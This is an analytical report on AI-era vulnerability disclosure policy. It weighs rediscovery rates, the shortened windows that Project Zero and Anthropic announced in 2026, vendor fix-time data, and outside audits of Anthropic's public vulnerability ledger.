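The shorter window helps only if the maintainers also work faster. Suppose they need 60 days to fix a flaw. At the higher rediscovery rate, a flaw has a 94.5% chance of staying secret each month, so under a 90-day window it stays secret until it is fixed 89% of the time. Under a 30-day window, the finder publishes on day 30, so the flaw can stay secret until it is fixed only if the maintainers halve their time. The shorter window therefore protects more flaws only if more than 94.5% of maintainers do that. If others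 found half of all such flaws within a month, the threshold would fall to half the maintainers. This comparison treats one rediscovery as being as bad as publication, which favors the shorter window, but it also ignores what users can do to protect themselves once they know the details, which favors the longer one.

The formula also treats every flaw as equally hard to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of rediscovery within a year, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The yearly average is still 50%, but the chance within 30 days rises from 5.5% to 9.1%, because others find the easy flaws early. Most flaws still secret after 90 days are hard ones, which may stay secret for years.

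Tests of AI models suggest that flaws divide in this way. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compares eight AI agents. Nearly all of them found the easy flaws, and the best four each found about three-quarters of all the flaws. But all eight missed the same 23, far more than if their mistakes were independent. The rate can also jump when a new model comes out. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed, and it missed only four that its predecessor had found.

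The formula starts counting on day 0, but an attacker may have found the flaw before then or may learn of it from a leak. It also treats every rediscovery the same, although a second researcher who reports the flaw does users no harm.

### Estimates from before AI search

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimates that independent finders discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year, a much higher figure than RAND's. The estimate is based on records of flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android.

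Both estimates could be right for the flaws they cover, because neither comes from a random sample. People who keep flaws secret to use them have reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Browsers and phones, by contrast, attract many researchers who look in the same places. Both estimates probably miss many of the rediscoveries that matter most, because attackers don't report the flaws they find.

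Even at 20% a year, the formula gives only a 5.4% chance within 90 days, so most flaws would have stayed secret past the usual window. Project Zero, however, believed that attackers already had the flaws it reported often enough to justify a deadline, though it admitted that it could not know how often.

### Duplicate reports since 2025

Anthropic gave rising rediscovery as a main reason for shortening its disclosure windows in November 2026. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no number. Anthropic could probably calculate one, but its dashboard does not show bugs that someone else had already reported.

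One of the cases with the clearest dates is a flaw in OpenSSL's encryption code. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, reported it on 6 January 2026. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, a researcher at Anthropic reported the same flaw on 10 March, 63 days later. OpenSSL released the fix on 7 April, 91 days after AISLE's report, so at least two companies knew about the flaw for the last four weeks before the fix. Under a 30-day disclosure window, the details would have been public before Anthropic's report and two months before the fix.

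Other researchers also reported two more of the five flaws that AISLE found for that April release. In OpenSSL's January release, AISLE found all twelve flaws, and someone else reported only one of them, 33 days later, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026). The share of AISLE's flaws that others also reported rose from one in twelve to three in five within ten weeks, but these numbers are tiny and concern a single famous target. AISLE also uses these results to advertise its product.

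Maintainers of other projects also describe duplicate reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimates that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. Bagnall was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen several independent groups use AI to find the same flaw during its embargo. Another participant in the thread had seen little evidence of duplication, having sent about a dozen reports to one large project without being told that any was a duplicate.

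Assuming that Samba's flaws stay secret for 90 days on average, Bagnall's guess of a one-third chance of rediscovery during that period corresponds to about 81% a year. That is well above even the invented rate in the table.

Duplicates are especially likely when something has drawn attention to the same code. Fifteen people reported one Windows flaw that remained after Microsoft incompletely fixed a well-known bug. *Fuzzers vs. AI*, a Project Zero post on the blog that describes this case, compares two tools that search Chrome's JavaScript engine: Big Sleep, an AI tool, and a fuzzer, which looks for crashes by generating huge numbers of test inputs. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25% overlap. Since that method tends to miss some overlap, Project Zero also ran dedicated experiments, which put it at roughly 60%. Either way, many of the flaws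 were within reach of only one of the tools, though attackers can run both.

None of these figures measures how often the second finder is an attacker. In the 2025 SQLite case, attackers seem to have found the flaw first, and Big Sleep then found it from signs of a coming attack. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that Google would not name the attackers or describe the signs, so outsiders cannot check its account. If Google's account is right, secrecy could not have kept the flaw from these attackers because they already knew about it.

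Detected attacks have not risen with the number of AI findings. The security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general in the first half of 2026. The share that attackers had found by themselves could be lower, because the 14 may include flaws they learned of from the patch or the advisory, or higher, because some attacks go unnoticed.

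### How easily a second AI finds the same flaw

Researchers can also test rediscovery directly by giving one AI the code in which another AI found a flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models this way, five of which anyone can download, on 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had discovered. A model was credited with finding a vulnerability only if it identified the same code path, cause, conditions for attack and impact.

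The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Twelve attempts across three inexpensive models found 70, for a total of $66. Results depended heavily on the programming language. At least one model found each of the 24 flaws in JavaScript, but nine of the 45 flaws in C, the language of much basic infrastructure, were missed by all ten models even with extra background information.

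The test was easier than a real search because the models knew which files to examine. Those files had a median of 911 lines, while an attacker has to search a whole project and then sort real flaws from false alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a second finder could recognise a flaw than of how soon one would find it.

Flaws found by the strongest models seem harder for other models to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) covers six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. The test models again received the right file. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a downloadable model, found none.

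That advantage lasts only until other models catch up. Lbath and colleagues find that downloadable models match the scores of closed ones on security benchmarks after about eight months. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model released four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, nearly matched it at building browser attacks. Eight months is longer than any of the disclosure windows, so a flaw that a restricted model finds on its first day could well stay secret for 90 days, but one it finds in the seventh month may stay secret for only a few weeks.

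Lbath and colleagues note that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as public from the start. This seems reasonable for flaws that a cheap model finds in minutes, but for flaws that are harder to find, it gives up protection that may still be worth having.

### The windows announced in November 2026

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter windows within three days of each other.

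Since 2021, Project Zero had waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, provided the vendor met the 90-day deadline. Willis (2021) explained that the extra month was to give users time to install the patch. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich replaced this with a fixed publication date 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. This period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped its grace period.

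On 16 November, Anthropic cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep their old deadlines. After a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer does not answer, it will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

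The table shows the day on which full details would normally come out, counted from the private report and without extensions.

| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 80 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
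| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 65 | 125 | 90 |
| Anthropic, high or critical, reports from 2027 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, other flaws, reports from 2027 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Project Zero's first step delays publication in some cases. When a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20, the details now come out 40 days later than under the old rule. Publication comes earlier only when the fix arrives after day 60. A vendor can ask Project Zero to publish sooner. The fixed date simplifies the process, which Silvanovich wants both sides to be able to automate instead of negotiating over each bug.

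Anthropic's rules leave more room for negotiation. Anthropic may give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for seven days and may allow seven more. It also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 extra days. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a date, because severity affects how much damage an attack does, not how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

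The wording of Anthropic's policy is also hard to follow. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity pointed out that in the old version Anthropic promised to release details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but also to wait 45 days after a patch. The new version has the same two clauses with shorter periods. The table is based on the assumption that the wait after a patch applies to the full technical details and the earlier date to a less complete account.

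Anthropic gave no deadline for AI findings that no person has reviewed, so the new windows do not cover them (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). This could exclude many reports, since most of Anthropic's reports go out without an outside firm's review, though its own staff may have checked some of them.

### Anthropic's overdue findings

Anthropic has not kept to its existing disclosure window. When it announced the new one, it disclosed that some high- and critical-severity reports were more than 90 days old, past their deadline and still unpublished. Anthropic is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports on its dashboard. It did not say how many reports are overdue.

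In June, Garrity had already counted ten unpublished findings that had passed 90 days and 168 more that would do so within the next 30. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by the time the ledger launched in May. On 2 November it knew of patches for only 629 of all its reported findings, so at least 967 of the reports sent by May had gone more than five months without a known fix, assuming Anthropic still counts them all. That figure includes milder flaws and some reports that are probably mistaken, so it is not a count of overdue serious flaws.

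Anthropic's delay may have helped maintainers who were close to a fix, but it also means that Anthropic applied the 90-day window less strictly than it was written. At the hypothetical 50% rate, a flaw kept secret for 120 days has a 20% chance of rediscovery, compared with 16% at 90 days. If Anthropic believes that rediscovery is rising, it should worry most about the oldest unpublished flaws.

### Does a delay after the patch still help?

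Project Zero and Anthropic draw different conclusions from the same change in technology. Project Zero's Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and attack as zero and argues that an extra month of silence gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic waits 30 days so that users further down the supply chain can install the fix before detailed attack instructions are public. It may shorten the wait if the details are already known or if defenders need them to stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

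Laboratory demonstrations support Silvanovich's claim. Lbath and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browsers from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox from information that was public when each came out.

Records of real attacks do not yet show the same acceleration. Lbath and colleagues looked at vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of the CVE record. The median delay from record to listing was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026, with no clear trend. The security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average.

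These figures include only flaws that attackers exploited, so they cannot show how many more flaws attackers would have exploited with better instructions. Silvanovich's assumption of zero delay is sensible for a vendor planning its updates, since some attackers can already work that fast. That assumption is a weaker argument for publishing full details at once, because other attackers may lack the skill or patience to start from a patch. Bagnall argues that because AI helps people build attacks from patches, it matters more that everyone releases the fix at the same time, at least against opportunistic attackers with little skill.

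The benefit of a 30-day wait depends on how quickly users update. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. In companies, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. A 30-day wait therefore gives perhaps half of users time to update before the details reach attackers who need them, but the slowest users are still exposed when it ends.

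In the picture-library example, the maintainers released their fix on day 30, the phone maker released its own update on day 60, and one phone owner installed that update on day 75. The details would come out 15 days before that owner was safe under Anthropic's new wait, on day 60, and 45 days before under Project Zero's rule for 2028, on day 30.

Project Zero has long argued that attackers study patches closely while most defenders lack the resources to, so withholding details after a patch is released mainly keeps defenders uninformed. AI weakens this argument too, since defenders can now ask a model to explain a patch. Withholding details probably still helps where the code is private and updates are slow, and helps least where anyone can read the fix in a public repository.

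### Vendors' objections and hard cases

Before announcing its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They objected mainly that a sudden change would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that a harsh deadline would lead vendors to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones from other finders, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they could not reach. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term value, and therefore phased in the shorter windows.

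The objection that publishing unfixed flaws exposes users has become stronger in one respect. Project Zero used to reply that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes a lot of further work. By July 2025 it had published 95 flaws without a patch, 4.5% of the total. Both parts of that reply now look doubtful, because AI does more of the further work and a 30-day deadline may leave many more flaws unfixed than a 90-day one did. In a sample of the Zero Day Initiative's advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors had 120 days for most of those flaws and may have used the time because they had it, but they would have to work much faster for a 30-day rule to avoid exposing users.

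Some flaws take a long time to fix even when the vendor works hard. A processor maker cannot replace the chips it has already sold, so it has to work around a flaw by changing several layers of software. Anthropic expects similar difficulties with critical infrastructure and with flaws in a technical standard, where every product that follows the standard has to change. In those cases, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

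Project Zero grants an exception only if publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could prevent. It has granted five in 12 years. The longest kept Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws, private for 216 days. Silvanovich also urges vendors to prepare other ways of protecting users in an emergency, such as temporarily disabling the affected code, because attackers may find a flaw first.

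An exception gives the vendor more time but doesn't make the flaw any harder to find. Over 216 days, the chance of rediscovery would be 3.4% at RAND's rate and 34% at the invented rate. Keeping the flaw secret could still be the better choice if no remedy existed and publication would expose nearly every computer, but the vendor would need a plan for when somebody else finds it.

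## Does public tracking make fixes arrive sooner?

Shorter disclosure windows protect users only if maintainers also work faster, and many supporters of openness expect publicity to make them do so. A register can create publicity in three ways. With a public deadline, the vendor knows when the finder will publish the details. With a public notice, customers and competitors can see that a named product has an unfixed flaw. Public totals show how many reports have led to patches, but they don't put pressure on any particular maintainer. Evidence that one of these works doesn't show that the other two do, and the evidence is strongest for deadlines.

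### Deadlines

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined vulnerability records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so, and found that publishing the flaw raised that likelihood nearly two and a half times. For a hypothetical vendor, raising the daily chance of a patch from 1% to 2.4% would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 42. An earlier version of the study, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, estimated that instant publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

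Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better contacts at the vendors and gave them useful analysis. How quickly a vendor responds may therefore depend on who reports the flaw, as well as on whether the report is public.

A later blog post, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalyses data from the same researchers on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones, perhaps because finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concludes that private flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model. However, its printed results seem to show the opposite, because the number for private flaws is positive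 on average, and in a model of this kind a positive number means an earlier patch. The model also fits the data poorly, so it neither confirms nor refutes the published study.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publishing a flaw, not of setting a deadline for publication. A vendor with 60 days left on a deadline has less immediate reason to worry about attackers than one whose flaw is already public. The deadline can reasonably be expected to make the vendor hurry too, but the study does not show by how much.

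The FAQ by Project Zero (2019), updated in July 2025, reports how quickly vendors fixed flaws under the team's deadlines. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since February 2015, when the team introduced its grace period, vendors fixed 84.5% within 90 days and another 12.4% within the grace period. Project Zero also observed one vendor responding 40% faster over seven years to reports about the same product, and another doubling how often it released security updates. Many fixes had taken more than six months before the team set deadlines, so the deadlines probably sped up some vendors. But the team had no comparison group of vendors without deadlines, and other things changed in those years, including how much companies spent on security.

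Fix times also fell while the deadline stayed at 90 days. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that the average dropped from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen suspected that vendors had grown used to deadlines and learned from each other, but warned that the sample was small and that the team's choice of targets could have affected the average.

For 75 flaws in open-source browsers, Schoen also found that developers took about 9 days on average to put a fix in the public code, and users then waited another 37 for a release that contained it. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the wait for a release was 61 days. A deadline can therefore save more time by getting vendors to release updates more often than by getting developers to write code faster. Schoen thought that Microsoft's monthly update cycle explained why the company relied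 so heavily on the grace period. The cycle may still matter, because Microsoft took 92 to 95 days to fix five of the flaws reported in 2025.

### Notices

If notices speed up fixes, the effect should appear on the Reporting Transparency pages. The table gives median fix times from Project Zero's pages for flaws reported in 2025 (last updated on 17 March 2026) and for 2026 (last updated on 3 November). It counts a repeated row once and uses 90 days for one Pixel flaw listed at 98, because the two dates in that row are 90 days apart.

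| Vendor | Fixed flaws, 2025 | Median days, 2025 | Fixed flaws, 2026 | Median days, 2026 | First protected device "Unknown", both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 | 93.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 0 of 14 |
| Samsung Mobile | 9 | 54 | 8 | 75.5 | 16 of 17 |
| Adobe | 7 | 49 | 9 | 42 | 16 of 16 |
| Google | 6 | 148.5 | 6 | 43 | 6 of 12 |
| Apple | 0 | – | 11 | 60 | 10 of 11 |
| Oracle | 0 | – | 5 | 36 | 0 of 5 |
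| Linux | 0 | – | 5 | 26 | 5 of 5 |
| Imagination | 0 | – | 4 | 85.5 | 4 of 4 |
| FreeType | 0 | – | 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Others | 3 | 83 | 3 | 89 | 4 of 6 |
| All | 37 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 65 of 94 |

The overall median time to fix fell from 75 days in 2025 to 42 in 2026, but most of that drop comes from when the count was taken. Flaws reported in September and fixed within weeks are already in the 2026 figure, while slower ones from the same month are still open and so not yet counted. A fairer comparison uses only reports at least 90 days old and treats the overdue ones as slower than any fix that met the deadline. By that measure, the median fell from 76.5 days to 70.5.

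Google's median of 43 days for 2026 is especially misleading because it leaves out five overdue flaws. Of the ten Google flaws whose deadline had passed, the company had fixed only four on time.

The share of flaws fixed by day 90 can also be compared with Schoen's figures from before the notices began:

| Flaws reported | Public notice | Reports past day 90 | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed late or still unfixed |
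|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | No | 354 | 294 (83%) | 60 (17%) |
| June to December 2025 | Yes | 38 | 25 (66%) | 13 (34%) |
| January to early August 2026 | Yes | 46 | 37 (80%) | 9 (20%) |

Vendors met the deadline less often after the notices began, but this is weak evidence that notices slow them down. Microsoft and Google accounted for 12 of the 13 flaws that missed the deadline in 2025, and eight of the late fixes arrived within the grace period that Project Zero still allowed. FreeType's maintainers improved the 2026 figure by fixing four flaws within four days each. With so few reports, a change in which products Project Zero examines can easily hide any effect of the notices. Among vendors with several fixes in both years, Samsung Mobile got slower and Adobe got slightly faster.

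These figures also lack a comparison group. Project Zero publishes a notice for every flaw, so no similar flaws from the same months went without one. Earlier years aren't a good comparison either, because AI has since changed how many reports vendors receive and how they write patches.

Even a clear fall in fix times would not show that users were safer sooner. Willis introduced the notices to get updates onto devices, but the date the first device was protected is "Unknown" for 19 of the 37 fixed flaws from 2025 (51%) and 46 of the 57 from 2026 (81%). Much of the increase is because there were fewer reports about Windows, whose fixes always have this date. Without Microsoft, the shares are 76% and 84%.

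The maintainers of FreeType, a font library used in many products, fixed its four flaws almost at once, but the page doesn't record when any of those fixes first reached a user, so readers can't tell how long users stayed exposed. In the picture-library example, the page would show a fix time of 30 days, although the phone owner was exposed until day 75. The notices are meant to shorten the 45 days in between.

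### Anthropic's patched share

When the ledger opened on 22 May 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of the 1,596 findings it had reported, or 6.1%. By 2 November, 164 days later, it knew of patches for 629 of 5,087, or 12.4%. The share doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic added about 3,500 reports and learned of only 532 more patches.

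The share of reports fixed would probably have risen even without a ledger, because older reports have had more time to lead to a patch. Suppose a lab sends maintainers 100 reports at the start of each month, and they fix five from each batch every month. At the end of the second month, they have fixed 15 of 200 reports, or 7.5%. At the end of the sixth, they have fixed 105 of 600, or 17.5%, although they are still fixing each batch at the same rate.

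New reports also lower the share patched. If the same lab sends another 600 reports on the last day of the sixth month, the share drops from 17.5% to 8.75%. Anthropic's reports more than tripled between May and November, so its 12.4% includes many that maintainers had hardly had time to read, and Anthropic itself calls patches a lagging indicator.

The totals do not show how many of the reports that Anthropic had sent by May were fixed by November. The share could have stayed at 6%, if all the later patches were for newer reports, or risen as high as 39%, if they were all for the earlier ones. A useful figure would be the share of each month's reports patched after 30, 60 and 90 days.

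Changes in how Anthropic counts and sends reports also affect the share. In November, Anthropic stopped counting duplicates. If, hypothetically, these included 500 unpatched reports, removing them would by itself have raised the share from 11.3% to 12.4%. Anthropic also considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more, which could raise the share if maintainers who keep up receive more of the new reports.

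The ledger also seems unlikely to hurry maintainers, because its sealed entries do not show customers which maintainers are slow. Anthropic's private deadline is more likely to have an effect. The ledger's totals could still help by persuading companies to pay for more of the work.

### When maintainers have no time to spare

Publicity can change what maintainers do first, but it does not give them more time. If each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports took four hours before anyone wrote a fix, a low figure by Stenberg's account of curl, the total would be about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. That work is spread over 680 projects, but many of their maintainers are volunteers who also receive reports from other finders.

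When a vendor has limited time, faster work on one flaw can delay work on another. The vendors raised this worry with Silvanovich, and such delays have already happened to some extent. Project Zero acknowledges in its FAQ that some vendors have prioritized its reports at the expense of reports without a deadline.

Public deadlines can speed up some fixes by delaying others. Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a month and has 30 waiting. If it takes them in random order, the average flaw waits two months. If ten of the flaws have public deadlines and the team fixes those first, their average wait falls to one month, while the other 20 wait two and a half months on average. The average over all 30 is still two months, but the finder who set the deadlines would see the fix times for those ten halve. If the most dangerous flaws are among the other 20, users are worse off.

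Schoen similarly warns that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on others because they trust the team's reports and know it will publish. The 84.5% fixed within 90 days therefore cannot show how quickly the same vendors handle reports from anyone else.

To address displacement, Project Zero says more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by their impact. That would remove the unfair advantage of the finders who already set them. In the example, however, the average wait would still be two months unless the team also became more productive. Deadlines probably speed up companies more than volunteer projects, because companies can respond by hiring engineers or releasing updates more often, which volunteer projects usually can't do.

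One way finders can reduce the load on maintainers is to pace their reports. Anthropic does this, basing the pace partly on severity, so flaws wait at Anthropic instead of in the maintainer's queue. Someone else can still discover a flaw during that wait, and fix times do not include the delay because they are measured from the report.

Finders can also attach patches to their reports. Project Zero often suggests one, and works with the maintainer on complicated flaws. But it has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, so someone who knows the software still has to check them. Trail of Bits, whose engineers also write patches, has had about twice as large a share of its findings patched as Anthropic. Supplying patches may partly explain the difference, but so many of Trail of Bits' accepted fixes are for one project, Scapy, that the two programmes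 are not really comparable.

Better preparation can prevent some useless reports. Before the Apache Software Foundation scanned its projects, its security team reviewed each project's threat model, which sets out the attacks the software is supposed to withstand. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, these reviews made scanning about a fifth cheaper and spared maintainers findings outside the model. The reviews address the complaint that AI reports often misjudge a project's security model.

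Public totals may have helped bring about funding for fixes. In May, Anthropic warned that checking, reporting and patching had become the new bottleneck, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. In August it put $35 million in Claude credits into a fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, after an earlier $4 million, SecurityWeek reports. The grants will pay for fixing flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and finding designs that rule out whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). However, the credits pay for the use of a model and do not pay volunteers for the time they spend checking its patches.

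### Reports that nobody has checked

Anthropic also has too few people to check what its models find. On 8 October 2026, it opened OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers receive findings without waiting for human review (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

Projects that join OSS Scanner get free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the service to Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source projects with fuzzers instead of language models. The service's reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Anthropic accepts established projects that matter for infrastructure or users' security, such as libraries that process untrusted files. It usually turns down new projects and copies of existing ones.

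Anthropic argues that maintainers now receive good reports from language models instead of mostly worthless ones. As evidence of progress, it cites a benchmark on which models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But a model that finds most of the real flaws can still raise many false alarms, so the benchmark does not show how much checking maintainers will have to do. Cornelißen objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have the time.

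Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and describes the service as meant for projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service is voluntary, so a small project can stay out. Projects that join will probably fix flaws faster than average anyway, so comparing them with other projects would exaggerate the benefit.

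The service also makes the usual measure of speed, the time from private report to fix, unreliable. Suppose a finding waits 60 days for Anthropic's review and the maintainer then takes 30 days to fix it. Users get the fix 90 days after discovery, but a register that counts from the private report records 30 days. With OSS Scanner, the maintainer gets the finding at once, spends 15 days checking it and takes the same 30 days to fix it. Users get the fix 45 days after discovery instead of 90, but the recorded time rises from 30 days to 45.

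### How to measure the effect

An experiment could separate the effect of a public notice from other influences on fix times. Finders would give all vendors the same deadline but publish notices for only half of the products, chosen at random. They should randomize by product rather than by flaw, or by vendor where one team handles several products, because a notice about one flaw could delay the team's work on another. For each flaw, they would record when the vendor released a fix, when downstream companies released it, and how many users had installed it by a set day. They would also have to track serious flaws reported by other finders, to see whether vendors now took longer to fix them.

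Such a study would need nearly 400 products in each group to reliably detect a difference if 50% of products without a notice, and 60% of those with one, had a downstream update by day 60. Project Zero's 2026 page lists only 14 recipients of its reports. Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 projects, so it could come close to the required total of nearly 800 on its own, but it would have to start naming products.

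Researchers will soon be able to test whether shorter deadlines speed up fixes without assigning deadlines at random. Project Zero's window falls from 90 days to 60 in February 2027, while the Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days. If the Initiative keeps that deadline, researchers could compare how quickly the same vendors fix flaws reported by each organisation before and after the change. If vendors fixed Project Zero's reports faster and the Initiative's no slower, the shorter deadline probably helped. If they took longer over the Initiative's reports, they may only have changed the order of their work. The comparison should start before November 2026, when Project Zero announced the change, in case vendors sped up early.

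To test the effect of publishing totals, Anthropic could release the share of reported flaws that each project has patched, taking the projects in random order over several months, and check whether maintainers worked faster after their project's figure was published. It would have to leave out projects with so few reports that the figure would point attackers to a particular unfixed flaw. The experiment with notices would need the same precaution. Small libraries would be the riskiest to include, but without them the results would provide little evidence about volunteer projects.

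## Can outsiders check a lab's totals?

Any study of whether publicity speeds fixes needs trustworthy counts of reports and patches. For flaws found by AI, those counts usually come from the lab that found them. Schneier objected to having to trust Anthropic. He was also puzzled that maintainers had patched almost none of the announced vulnerabilities, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". The missing details also limit what critics can show. When Schneier asserted that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws, a reader replied that nobody could say so without the unreleased data.

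Patrick Garrity at VulnCheck has made the most persistent attempt to check Anthropic's numbers. The company sells vulnerability data and ends its posts with ads for its own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. It therefore has a reason to stress the gaps in other people's records, but most of its counts come from public pages, so anyone can repeat them.

### Searching the CVE list

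In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and before the ledger existed, VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 matches. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them, and the other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them. Firefox accounted for 28 of the 40 and wolfSSL for nine, with one each for OpenSSL, FreeBSD and nginx. Only the FreeBSD record could be tied explicitly to Glasswing, and 30 of the 40 dated from before the announcement.

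At the time, Anthropic was reporting thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The 40 records could not confirm or refute that, because a CVE search finds only published flaws whose credits name the finder. Counting the credits is also error-prone. VulnCheck attributed ten of the 40 to the security firm Calif, working with Anthropic, but listed only nine.

### Auditing the ledger

The ledger should have made such searches unnecessary, but in June Garrity found that it still listed only the 27 fixed findings it had at launch. Anthropic had by then announced 88 published advisories. The ledger also omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only one tied to Glasswing in April. Garrity found that all 27 listed findings had been given CVE numbers, but the ledger included only 14 of them. For example, its entry for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost lacked the number shown in Ghost's own advisory.

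Garrity kept a separate list by reading CVE records and advisories. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he said he had traced about 85 published flaws to Anthropic while the ledger still showed 27.

Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, and Garrity audited it again in September and November. The table combines Garrity's September counts with the November counts that Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

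| Status in the ledger | Late August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed (reported, not marked fixed) | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Pre-disclosure (not yet reported) | 191 | 193 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |

The September audit found that Anthropic's own pages gave different totals for patched findings. The dashboard showed 421, more than twice the 202 that the ledger marked as fixed. By November the two numbers were 629 and 217. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger's numbers and concludes that only 15 more findings were fixed in two months, while the dashboard's total rose by 208.

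The most likely explanation is that Anthropic marks a finding as fixed in the ledger only after revealing it. Garrity matched the 202 fixed findings to 113 projects, which would be impossible if they were sealed, because sealed entries do not name the project. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation. If it is correct, about 412 patched findings were still sealed in November. The ledger's data file has a field for the patch date, so outsiders could check how many revealed findings have it filled in.

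Anthropic's usual wait of 45 days after a patch does not seem to explain all of that gap. The 421 patches in the August count were at least 68 days old by 2 November, so the ledger should have shown at least 421 fixed findings, but it showed 204 fewer. Some of the missing findings may have been duplicates, and Anthropic may have allowed extra time for others, but outsiders cannot tell whether either happened.

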